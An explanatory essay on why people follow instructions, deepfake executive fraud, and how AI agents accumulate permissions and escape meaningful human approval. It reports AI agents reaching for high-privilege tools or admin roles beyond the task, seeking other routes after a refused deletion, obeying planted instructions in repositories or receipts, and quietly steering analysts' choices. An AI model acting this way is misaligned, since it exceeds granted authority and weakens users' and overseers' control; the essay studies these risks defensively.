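In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when someone refused. Because doctors broke the rule against telephone orders so often, another breach was unlikely to make a nurse suspect an impostor.

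Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, when only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Their caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Both samples are small, but the fall from 21 of 22 to 2 of 18 is much too large to be due to chance.

Because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, their experiment can't show which one mattered. But a known doctor's name should, if anything, have made the nurses more likely to comply. They probably refused because they knew enough about Valium to judge the dose themselves and had someone to ask.

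People sometimes follow a wrong order even when colleagues are present. For *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues filmed 48 hospital teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician ordered a heart drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong route. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it if they challenged it poorly or if the actor behaved more hierarchically. These are associations, but they fit the idea that having colleagues present helps only if someone speaks up.

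Students did somewhat better in Violato and colleagues' *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2022). An actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 38 of 59 trainees directly challenged him. Speaking up about a visible failure is probably easier than refusing an order, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

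### Obedience in the laboratory

The best-known obedience experiments are Stanley Milgram's, from the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants believed were real. In the most famous version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

That figure doesn't describe human nature in general, though it is often quoted as if it did. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. The rate varied with the experimenter's legitimacy, how firmly he gave directions, how far he was from the participant, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey.

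People still obey in Milgram-style experiments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 participants in the usual role pressed all ten switches. This 90% shouldn't be compared with Milgram's 65%, because the scale stopped at 150 volts.

### A robot that had already made a mistake

If people comply because they believe an adviser is competent, they should comply less after watching it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a guide robot. Each participant first followed the robot in an ordinary task, and for half of them it navigated badly. Minutes later the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the robot pointed to a way out.

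All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it go wrong. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

Belief in the robot's competence doesn't explain this well, because its mistakes made no difference. Participants may have assumed that nobody would put an emergency robot in a building unless it worked, in which case they were relying on the institution behind it. Smoke and alarms also left them little time to think. Wagner, one of the researchers, reported in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people still tend to rely on robots in evacuations when they should not.

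People seem most likely to check an instruction when they can judge its content themselves, when asking is easy, and when they have no sign that a delay will do harm. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug and could ask a colleague, whereas Hofling's nurses had a caller in a hurry and the people in the robot experiment faced a fire. Whoever sends an instruction often controls how urgent it seems, since it is easy to claim that something is urgent.

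### What false instructions earn

The best real-world measure comes from business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer by email, sometimes from that person's real account, and asks someone to send money. The table uses complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, as reported in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
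|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Only investment fraud cost victims more than business email compromise in 2025. Ordinary phishing and spoofing drew nearly eight times as many complaints, but the average loss was about $1,100. Business email compromise is much more lucrative largely because the recipient is authorised to move an organisation's money.

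The totals leave out victims who never complained, and they don't measure how often the fraud works, because few people report a fake email they deleted. Even if staff catch 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the totals could be high because criminals send so much email. The data also don't separate the influence of the apparent sender's position from that of the channel, since they cover both imitation addresses and hijacked accounts.

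Only 135 of the complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, or about 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because a victim who doesn't realise that a voice was cloned won't mention AI in the complaint. Still, before the FBI began counting AI cases separately, criminals were already making nearly $3 billion a year by claiming roles they didn't hold, often with just a plain email.

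### Arup and Fideuram

The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a secret transaction. He was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference with what he took to be the finance chief and several colleagues.

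Everyone else on the call was fake. Police said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people online and used deepfake technology to imitate them (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports.

The employee doubted a written message, then settled his doubts by looking at his colleagues' faces on a video call, which would have been a sensible check a few years earlier. But the people who sent the message also supplied the call, so it wasn't independent confirmation. The conversation with headquarters was independent of both, and it ended the fraud.

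In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). The fraudsters also used AI to clone the voice of a well-known business lawyer.

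Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the payments (Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026)). About €95 million left the bank. Some of it came back, but €36 million was still missing in September, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

The finance department received the instruction from the real chairman, who would have confirmed it if anyone had phoned him. Once a false instruction convinces someone with the authority to pass it on, that person issues it as a genuine instruction, and later checks are much less likely to catch it.

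In November 2026, US authorities charged three people over an alleged $129 million scheme that used deepfake voices and video to impersonate executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*).

### AI systems in managerial roles

An AI system can get people to follow its instructions without impersonating anyone if an employer gives it a manager's work. Delivery and ride-hailing apps already assign jobs to drivers, who accept them because the company pays for completed trips. The software controls the channel through which drivers receive instructions, and the company backs those instructions.

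It is less clear whether people will treat an AI system as a boss in its own right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that people judge an instruction by the relationship it belongs to. An order that is appropriate from a boss to an employee, for example, would be out of place from the employee to the boss. They ask whether such norms will, or should, carry over to AI systems that fill human roles. They also point out that relationships with these systems involve a third party, the company that provides the AI and shapes what it does. An employee who obeys an AI manager may therefore be obeying both her employer and, less visibly, the model's developer.

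Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure obedience. The experiments with nurses and electric shocks used human authority figures, and the robot gave directions during a fire. None of them shows how staff would treat an AI manager over months of ordinary work, with time to learn which of its instructions they can safely ignore.

Whether people are penalized for refusing an instruction probably matters more than whether the manager who gives it is human. If a hospital had an AI agent assign shifts, nurses would soon learn what happened when they turned one down. If a human manager always excused them, the agent's assignments would in effect be suggestions. If the hospital docked their pay, the assignments would carry as much weight as the ward manager's, even with nurses who thought the agent incompetent.

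An AI assistant that writes in a manager's name can also send instructions she didn't intend. Suppose an operations director lets an agent answer her email, and it misreads a message and tells the stores team to throw out a batch of usable masks. The email carries her name and comes from her real address. Phoning her would expose the mistake, unless she has got used to answering "my assistant handles that, do what it says". If she has, her staff are in the same position as Fideuram's finance department.

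### When people refuse

Weber recognised that people obey a role only within a certain range of commands. Unusual requests therefore prompt questions, so fraudsters tend to ask a finance employee for a payment, which is a routine part of her job.

Many companies require staff to confirm a large payment or a change of bank details by calling a number already on file. This works because the caller chooses the channel, but it would fail if the agent that sent the instruction could also edit the phone directory.

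Banks make similar checks. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. A month earlier, the same account had received money from a fraud on a house buyer in Missouri, and the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, but only after a victim complained. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank whether the instructions were valid, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

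Instructions to many people are also harder to keep secret than instructions to one, because any recipient may query them. If each of *n* recipients independently queries an order with probability *c*, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *c*)^*n*. With *c* at 5%, roughly the share of Hofling's nurses who questioned the caller, a false order goes unqueried 95% of the time when sent to one person and about 8% of the time when sent to 50. Real recipients aren't independent, since seeing others comply may reassure them. Even so, the formula helps explain why the Arup fraudsters targeted one person who could make payments and surrounded him with fake colleagues.

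Law and professional duty give people reasons to refuse an order even when they believe it is genuine. A nurse can be liable for giving a dose she should have known was dangerous, whoever prescribed it, and a pharmacist can decline to fill a prescription from Utah's AI system. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who refused a doctor's order felt more personally responsible than those who complied.

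But people can refuse on these grounds only if they can see the harm. About half of Hofling's compliant nurses did not notice the dose limit printed on the label. Harm is even harder to see when someone divides a job into parts. For example, one employee exports a list of patients, another uploads a file to an outside server, and a third deletes the original. Each is following an ordinary request from the right address, and none of the tasks breaks the rules of their profession.

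## How AI agents accumulate permissions through routine delegation

An AI agent can end up with a dangerous combination of permissions that nobody decided to give it. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent can at first only place orders. In March a buyer lets it read suppliers' emails so that it can chase a late delivery. In May a clerk gives it access to the invoice system to track down a duplicate bill, and in August a manager lets it edit supplier records because a manufacturer has moved offices. Each had a good reason, and none had cause to check what the others had granted. By September the agent can read messages from strangers, see which invoices are due and change the bank account that receives the money.

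An AI agent accumulates permissions when people add them more often than they remove them, a pattern called privilege creep. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes this to permissions being easier to grant than to revoke, especially as people's jobs change. People also notice a missing permission quickly because it stops the agent's work, while an unnecessary one may cause no visible problem for years.

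### Borrowed and shared accounts

An agent that uses a person's account immediately gets the permissions that person has accumulated over years. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with an older type of access token that grants broad permissions. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository (project store) its user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. The extra access is risky because an attacker can reportedly plant text in a public repository that gets such an agent to publish its user's private repositories.

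An agent that uses a person's account also gains permissions over time, because when that person joins a new project, the agent in effect joins it too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding tool can control a browser in which the user has already logged in, and it connects to outside services under the user's identity.

Sometimes users can't narrow an agent's access. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. In that mode, ChatGPT opened Gmail without the approval that its ordinary chat mode required.

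Shared accounts accumulate permissions because each team adds the ones it needs. If five programs share an account, and each needs the same two permissions plus six of its own, the account holds 32 permissions and every program can use all of them. Whoever removes a permission risks breaking another team's work.

Surveys provide little evidence of how fast AI agents accumulate permissions. In the survey that the identity vendor Aembit paid for, the Cloud Security Alliance questioned respondents only once and didn't count permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite another vendor's analysis, in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure depends heavily on how the vendor counts, and it covers identities in general, not AI agents.

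### Widening access to unblock a task

When a task fails for lack of permission, the quickest fix is often to grant much broader access, because finding the exact missing permission takes time. AI agents also take this shortcut. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

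Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often agents choose high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would do. They wrote 544 simulated tasks and gave the agent six tools for each, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Any of the six could do the job. They also made some low-privilege tools fail temporarily with faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors.

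Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. The best, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 usually turned to a high-privilege tool only after low-privilege tools had failed. It chose one straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

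These agents were choosing among tools they already had, so the experiment doesn't measure requests for new permissions. Newer models may do better. But the experiment suggests that an agent will sometimes treat an unrelated fault as a reason to use more authority, and a user who wants the job finished may well let it.

### Standing "don't ask again" rules

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer. Users could skip this step by writing an allow-rule, which lets every matching command run without approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one by June, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

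Many of these rules permit nearly anything. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command to an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so an agent with that permission can write a short script to delete or upload files. Anthropic doesn't say what the two percentages are shares of. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has one that permits almost anything. If they refer only to people with rules, just under half of those people do, or about 24% of active users.

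A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

More experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Part of the increase may therefore reflect differences between heavy and light users rather than changes in the same people over time.

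Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they aren't simply inattentive. They may have more to gain from skipping approvals. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), one prompt led to about 12 actions for users who were expert at the task and five for novices. Approving each action would therefore take an expert more than twice as many clicks per prompt as a novice.

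Anthropic published the figures on allow-rules to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the old system worked badly. It also had evidence from an experiment with 1,053 testers that people approve dangerous commands. The new mode, the default on most individual and team plans since 14 August, ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is on. It doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

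### Passing authority to sub-agents

The Claude Code handbook says that the tool can delegate work to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run. If every copy has its parent's permissions, no identity gains new permissions, but as many as a thousand copies can use the existing ones.

Suppose an agent assigns a thousand copies of itself to read one web page each, and one page in a thousand contains hidden instructions that would work on the copy reading it. The chance that at least one copy follows such instructions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One agent reading all thousand pages would run the same risk. But each copy could have permission only to read its page, in which case the attacker would gain very little. This advantage is lost if every copy inherits all of the original agent's permissions.

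Ibrahim and Li's rule would avoid this by requiring each grant along a chain to be narrower than the last. Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) adds that the user may have assessed the parent agent but has never assessed the sub-agent.

### Old grants that stay

Even users who want to revoke a permission may be unable to do so within the product. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were operating system settings, where available, and uninstalling the app.

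Research systems also tend to lack clear ways to revoke permissions. Of 21 proposals for user-controlled agent permissions, Michael and Roesner found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire.

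Unused permissions can make a minor break-in much worse. *The Data Enclave Advantage* describes a Microsoft breach, separate from the one involving a stolen signing key, that began with an old test account. The account had accumulated elevated privileges over time, which let the attacker create malicious applications and extend the intrusion.

A grant can also become more powerful without anyone changing it. Zhang and Zhang consider a coding agent that a user authorises to diagnose a failed test. The agent later saves some untrusted text as a lasting rule, swaps a local tool for one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. If the original session continues, a rather different agent now holds the user's permission.

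### A model of the stock

A simple model shows how adding and removing permissions interact. Suppose people add *g* permissions each month and remove a fraction *r* of those the agent already holds. If it holds *S* permissions this month, next month it holds

(1 − *r*)*S* + *g*

If an agent gains *g* permissions a month and loses a fraction *r* of the *S* permissions it holds, its total stops changing when *rS* = *g*, or *S* = *g*/*r*. With six additions a month, the total approaches 300 if 2% are removed monthly and 30 if 20% are.

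In the long run, halving additions has the same effect as doubling the removal rate. Doubling the removal rate works faster, though, because halving additions doesn't remove any of the permissions an agent already holds. The table starts with an agent that holds 300 permissions.

| Change | Permissions after one year | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| None (6 added, 2% removed) | 300 | 300 |
| Halve additions to 3 | 268 | 150 |
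| Double removals to 4% | 242 | 150 |
| Stop additions entirely | 235 | 0 |
| Raise removals to 20% | 49 | 30 |

If a hospital froze all new permissions for a year, its agent would still have 235. If the hospital instead kept granting six a month but removed a fifth of the agent's permissions each month, the total would fall to 49.

Once the number of permissions is steady, the hospital removes six a month at either rate, because removals must equal additions. But each permission lasts 1/*r* months on average, which is 50 months at 2% and five months at 20%.

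The model treats every permission as equally likely to be removed, but people probably remove the ones they recognise and leave those whose purpose nobody remembers. It also gives permission to read a price list the same weight as permission to change bank details, and it ignores effective authority, which can grow much faster than the number of permissions when one permission leads to others. Removing permissions can also disrupt work. If a third of the six permissions removed each month are still in use, the hospital interrupts two pieces of work every month.

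### Short-lived and task-specific grants

Grants that expire automatically raise the removal rate without anyone having to review a list. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, use the example of an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, each of which needs one permission. They count the unnecessary permissions it holds at each step:

- If it gets all three at the start, it has two unnecessary permissions at every step, for a total of six.
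- If it gets each one when needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
- If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero.

Across 12 simulated workflows, the averages were 26, 13 and zero, compared with 117 for an agent with full access. The researchers also separately counted the permissions that an agent had used legitimately and no longer needed. This figure was 13 whether the agent had full access, got only the task's permissions at the start, or got each one as needed. Only expiry removed these leftover permissions.

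In a small test with the model Qwen2 7B, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction for an agent to send a second email to an outsider. The agent sent the email in all nine runs when it still had permission to send, and in none of the three when that permission had expired. It finished its real task every time. However, the researchers had told the system in advance exactly what each step needed, which no real system can know.

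In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a small language model read descriptions of office tasks at a fictional company and predict which of 15 permissions each task would need. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the available permissions, weighted by how dangerous they were, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

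However, 21% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced this to 11%, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both targets. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the system's performance, since it includes permissions that the system was wrong to remove.

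For an agent that does 50 tasks a day, a 21% failure rate means about ten interruptions. Users interrupted that often may go back to broad standing grants, and much of the creep starts this way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest a compromise in which agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work and get temporary ones for high-stakes tasks. This avoids many interruptions but depends on classifying tasks correctly. Zhou and Zhang add that even a grant that exactly fits the agent's plan can be too broad if the plan is more intrusive than necessary. For instance, an agent needs permission to disclose records if it sends them to an outside service for analysis, but not if it analyses them locally.

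Parkinson and colleagues propose making the agent itself take account of this. The agent would have a small set of permanent permissions and lease others using a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions would use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent could save budget by releasing a permission early.

The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and the ability to send information out or change things. The price multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses to grant the third. An agent that has read a stranger's email and a patient's file therefore can't send anything until it starts a new session, even if its task was to send a reply. Nobody has yet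 tested how often this would stop legitimate work.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Expiry limits how long an agent holds a permission, while a narrowing token limits what it can pass on. One well-known design, the macaroon, works as follows:

1. A service issues a token and computes a code from the token's identifier and a secret key that only the service knows.
2. The agent that holds the token adds a restriction, such as "orders under $500". It computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, then gives its sub-agent the restriction and the new code but not the old one.
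3. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't delete the first one, because that would require the old code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the new code to find it.
4. The service repeats the whole calculation from its secret key. If the final code matches, it accepts the token and enforces every restriction.

An agent can narrow a token without contacting the service, so this takes little work even with a thousand sub-agents. But the restrictions apply to each token separately, so they have the same weakness as separate budgets for each task. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent allowed to buy one item lets two sub-agents make one purchase each, and together they buy two. The remedy is again a shared record, which takes away some of the convenience.

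Restrictions can also disappear when one system translates them for another. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits the agent to send mail without specifying the message or recipient. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would also deliver mail from the agent to Bob.

The loss of usefulness comes from having to predict which permissions a sub-agent will need. A sub-agent that lacks one can't add it to its own token and has to ask an agent or person with broader authority. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but Noyan's result allows a rough estimate. If each of three successive handovers left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed, and the errors were independent, about 49% of tasks would finish without a further request.

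### A fixed ceiling on earned authority

Many organisations would like to give an agent more authority as it proves itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar approach, with strict limits for agents with poor reputations and more freedom for those with good ones. They acknowledge that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent can earn authority, but only below a ceiling that its performance can't move. The user fixes a set of permitted effects, *B*, at the start. Whatever set the system later proposes, the agent gets only the part that lies within *B*:

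active authority = proposed authority ∩ *B*

The system can reduce an agent's authority at any time but can increase it, up to a ceiling, only when specified evidence supports the change. Only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling. A hospital, for example, might let its agent order up to $5,000 at first and $20,000 after 500 correct orders, with a ceiling of $50,000 and no right to edit bank details. Even after 10,000 correct orders, the agent could not exceed $50,000 or edit bank details without a new grant.

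The ceiling exists because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success. Test results and error rates may show that it does its job well, but not that it can resist a malicious instruction or that its sub-agents deserve the same trust.

The grant also lists which changes to the agent leave it valid. If the agent gets a new model or tool that the list doesn't cover, the system suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would fall well below the ceiling. This rule addresses the case of the coding agent that gradually became a different agent.

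Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if an external monitor checks every protected action, judges the action's possible effects correctly and stays outside the agent's control. The proof also requires sub-agents to stay within a ceiling that a user set. These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that can run arbitrary programs.

They have not measured the drawbacks in practice, but they explain that a low ceiling interrupts useful work, while a high one provides little protection. A short list of permitted changes would also suspend the agent after harmless updates.

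In the stock model, a ceiling of 40 permissions would stop an agent from reaching 300, however rarely anyone removed one. It would not remove unused permissions below 40, so the hospital would still need expiry or regular reviews. The ceiling can also gradually rise, because a user who keeps reaching it can issue a new grant with a higher one, for much the same reasons that people write allow-rules.

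## Approval prompts and approvers who stop checking

Ceilings, budgets and expiring grants leave some actions for a person to approve one at a time. Her approval is supposed to add a second judgement before the action takes effect. If she approves requests without examining them, which is called rubber-stamping, her employer has a record of her consent but no more protection than if the agent had acted alone.

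### What an approver needs

An approver needs to know what an action will do, but many prompts don't show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effect. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script, for instance, lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had chosen to allow every action without being prompted.

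An approver also needs time and enough knowledge of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that she has to judge each step as an expert would, remember the plan it belongs to and foresee its consequences. She is often the agent's user as well, so she wants the job finished. They also revive the irony of automation, which Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she most needs to step in.

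Approvers must also be able to refuse. A hospital manager can't freely reject an order for surgical gloves if the stockroom will be empty tomorrow and nobody but the agent has time to place another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The paper recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent may respond to a refused delete command by looking for another way to delete the same file.

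### Why a sensible superior signs without looking

Approving requests without checking them can be a reasonable choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows this with a model in which a superior has the right to decide and a subordinate investigates the options.

There are several possible projects, and they look identical to anyone who hasn't studied them. At least one would be disastrous, so an uninformed superior would never pick one herself. She learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. The rest follows from who knows what:

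- If the superior is informed, she chooses the best project for her, which is worth *B*.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. She accepts, because the alternative is to do nothing and get nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

Before counting the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect

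*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The subordinate effectively makes the decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is. If these are 10% and 95%, he effectively decides 85.5% of the time. The superior still has all the formal authority, because she could overrule him in every one of those cases, but most of the real authority has passed to him without anyone transferring a right.

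Becoming fully informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the approver, so she has less reason to check as her adviser improves. Suppose a hospital manager signs supply contracts that an AI agent recommends, and the best contract would save $100,000. If *e* is 0.95 and *α* is 0.9, signing unread saves $85,500 on average, and studying the options herself would add $14,500. If both numbers rise to 0.99, studying the options adds only $1,990, and she is right to stop reading if it would take $2,000 worth of her time.

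Aghion and Tirole identify several factors that give subordinates more real authority. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each, and an urgent decision leaves less time to investigate. They also remark that members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it.

In their model, a superior can also gain from being too busy to interfere, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good projects. An AI agent probably doesn't need this encouragement, so a manager overloaded with requests from AI agents would lose control and get little in return.

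The argument for signing unread depends on the subordinate's favourite project never leaving the superior worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if a relevant project could lose money, the superior should withhold approval until she has information that rules it out. A dangerous command is such a project. Suppose a safe command is worth $5 to a company and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Approving everything unread beats refusing everything only if a dangerous command costs less than about $5,000 on average, and a deleted customer database would cost far more.

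### When an AI system prepares the decision

An AI system that drafts what a manager signs can easily have more information about the decision than the manager does. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign everything. Some of that authority belongs to the company that trained the system. A hospital can change the instructions it gives a commercial model, but not the training that makes the model favour some recommendations over others.

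Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The accompanying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this with 50 professional analysts. Each used an AI coding agent to analyse data on a policy and recommend whether to extend or end it. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

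The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent probably influenced the recommendation indirectly, because its leans on the four earlier decisions alone were enough to predict the recommendation 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

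More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. An auditor who read their explanations would therefore usually find no sign of the agent's influence. The decisions weren't necessarily bad, since both options were defensible.

### The planted-command experiment

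Deferring is understandable when the choice is between two reasonable methods, because that choice is hard, but refusing an obviously dangerous command should be easier. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on this with 1,053 professional testers. It had hired them through a research vendor, and they knew the experiment only as a coding study.

The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

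Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier in its "auto mode", a second AI model that reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had been.

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubts are about the setting. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The article refers to them as testers in the text and developers in one chart, so it is unclear how many write software for a living. Anthropic also doesn't say how many saw the command late in a session,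 or whether it assigned the timing at random. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so they may be overrepresented among the testers who got that far, which could explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, which is a reason for caution about the choice of commands, since "clearly dangerous" ones may favor a classifier. But people would still be far behind the classifier even if their result were three times better.

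People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Most of them allowed one that few people would mind, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

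However, the conditions were easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. When nearly every prompt is harmless, a user has far less reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

### What approval rates can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, since it shows that the same users do reject some proposals. But a plan contains many choices, so users may reject it because they prefer a different design, not because they have spotted a danger.

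Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. Prescribing software warns physicians about allergies and harmful drug combinations, and physicians can override the warnings. Here the software checks a person's decision, rather than a person checking the software's, but physicians also have to pick out a few important messages from many. Researchers call physicians' declining response to repeated warnings alert fatigue. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a research review, physicians at two large medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

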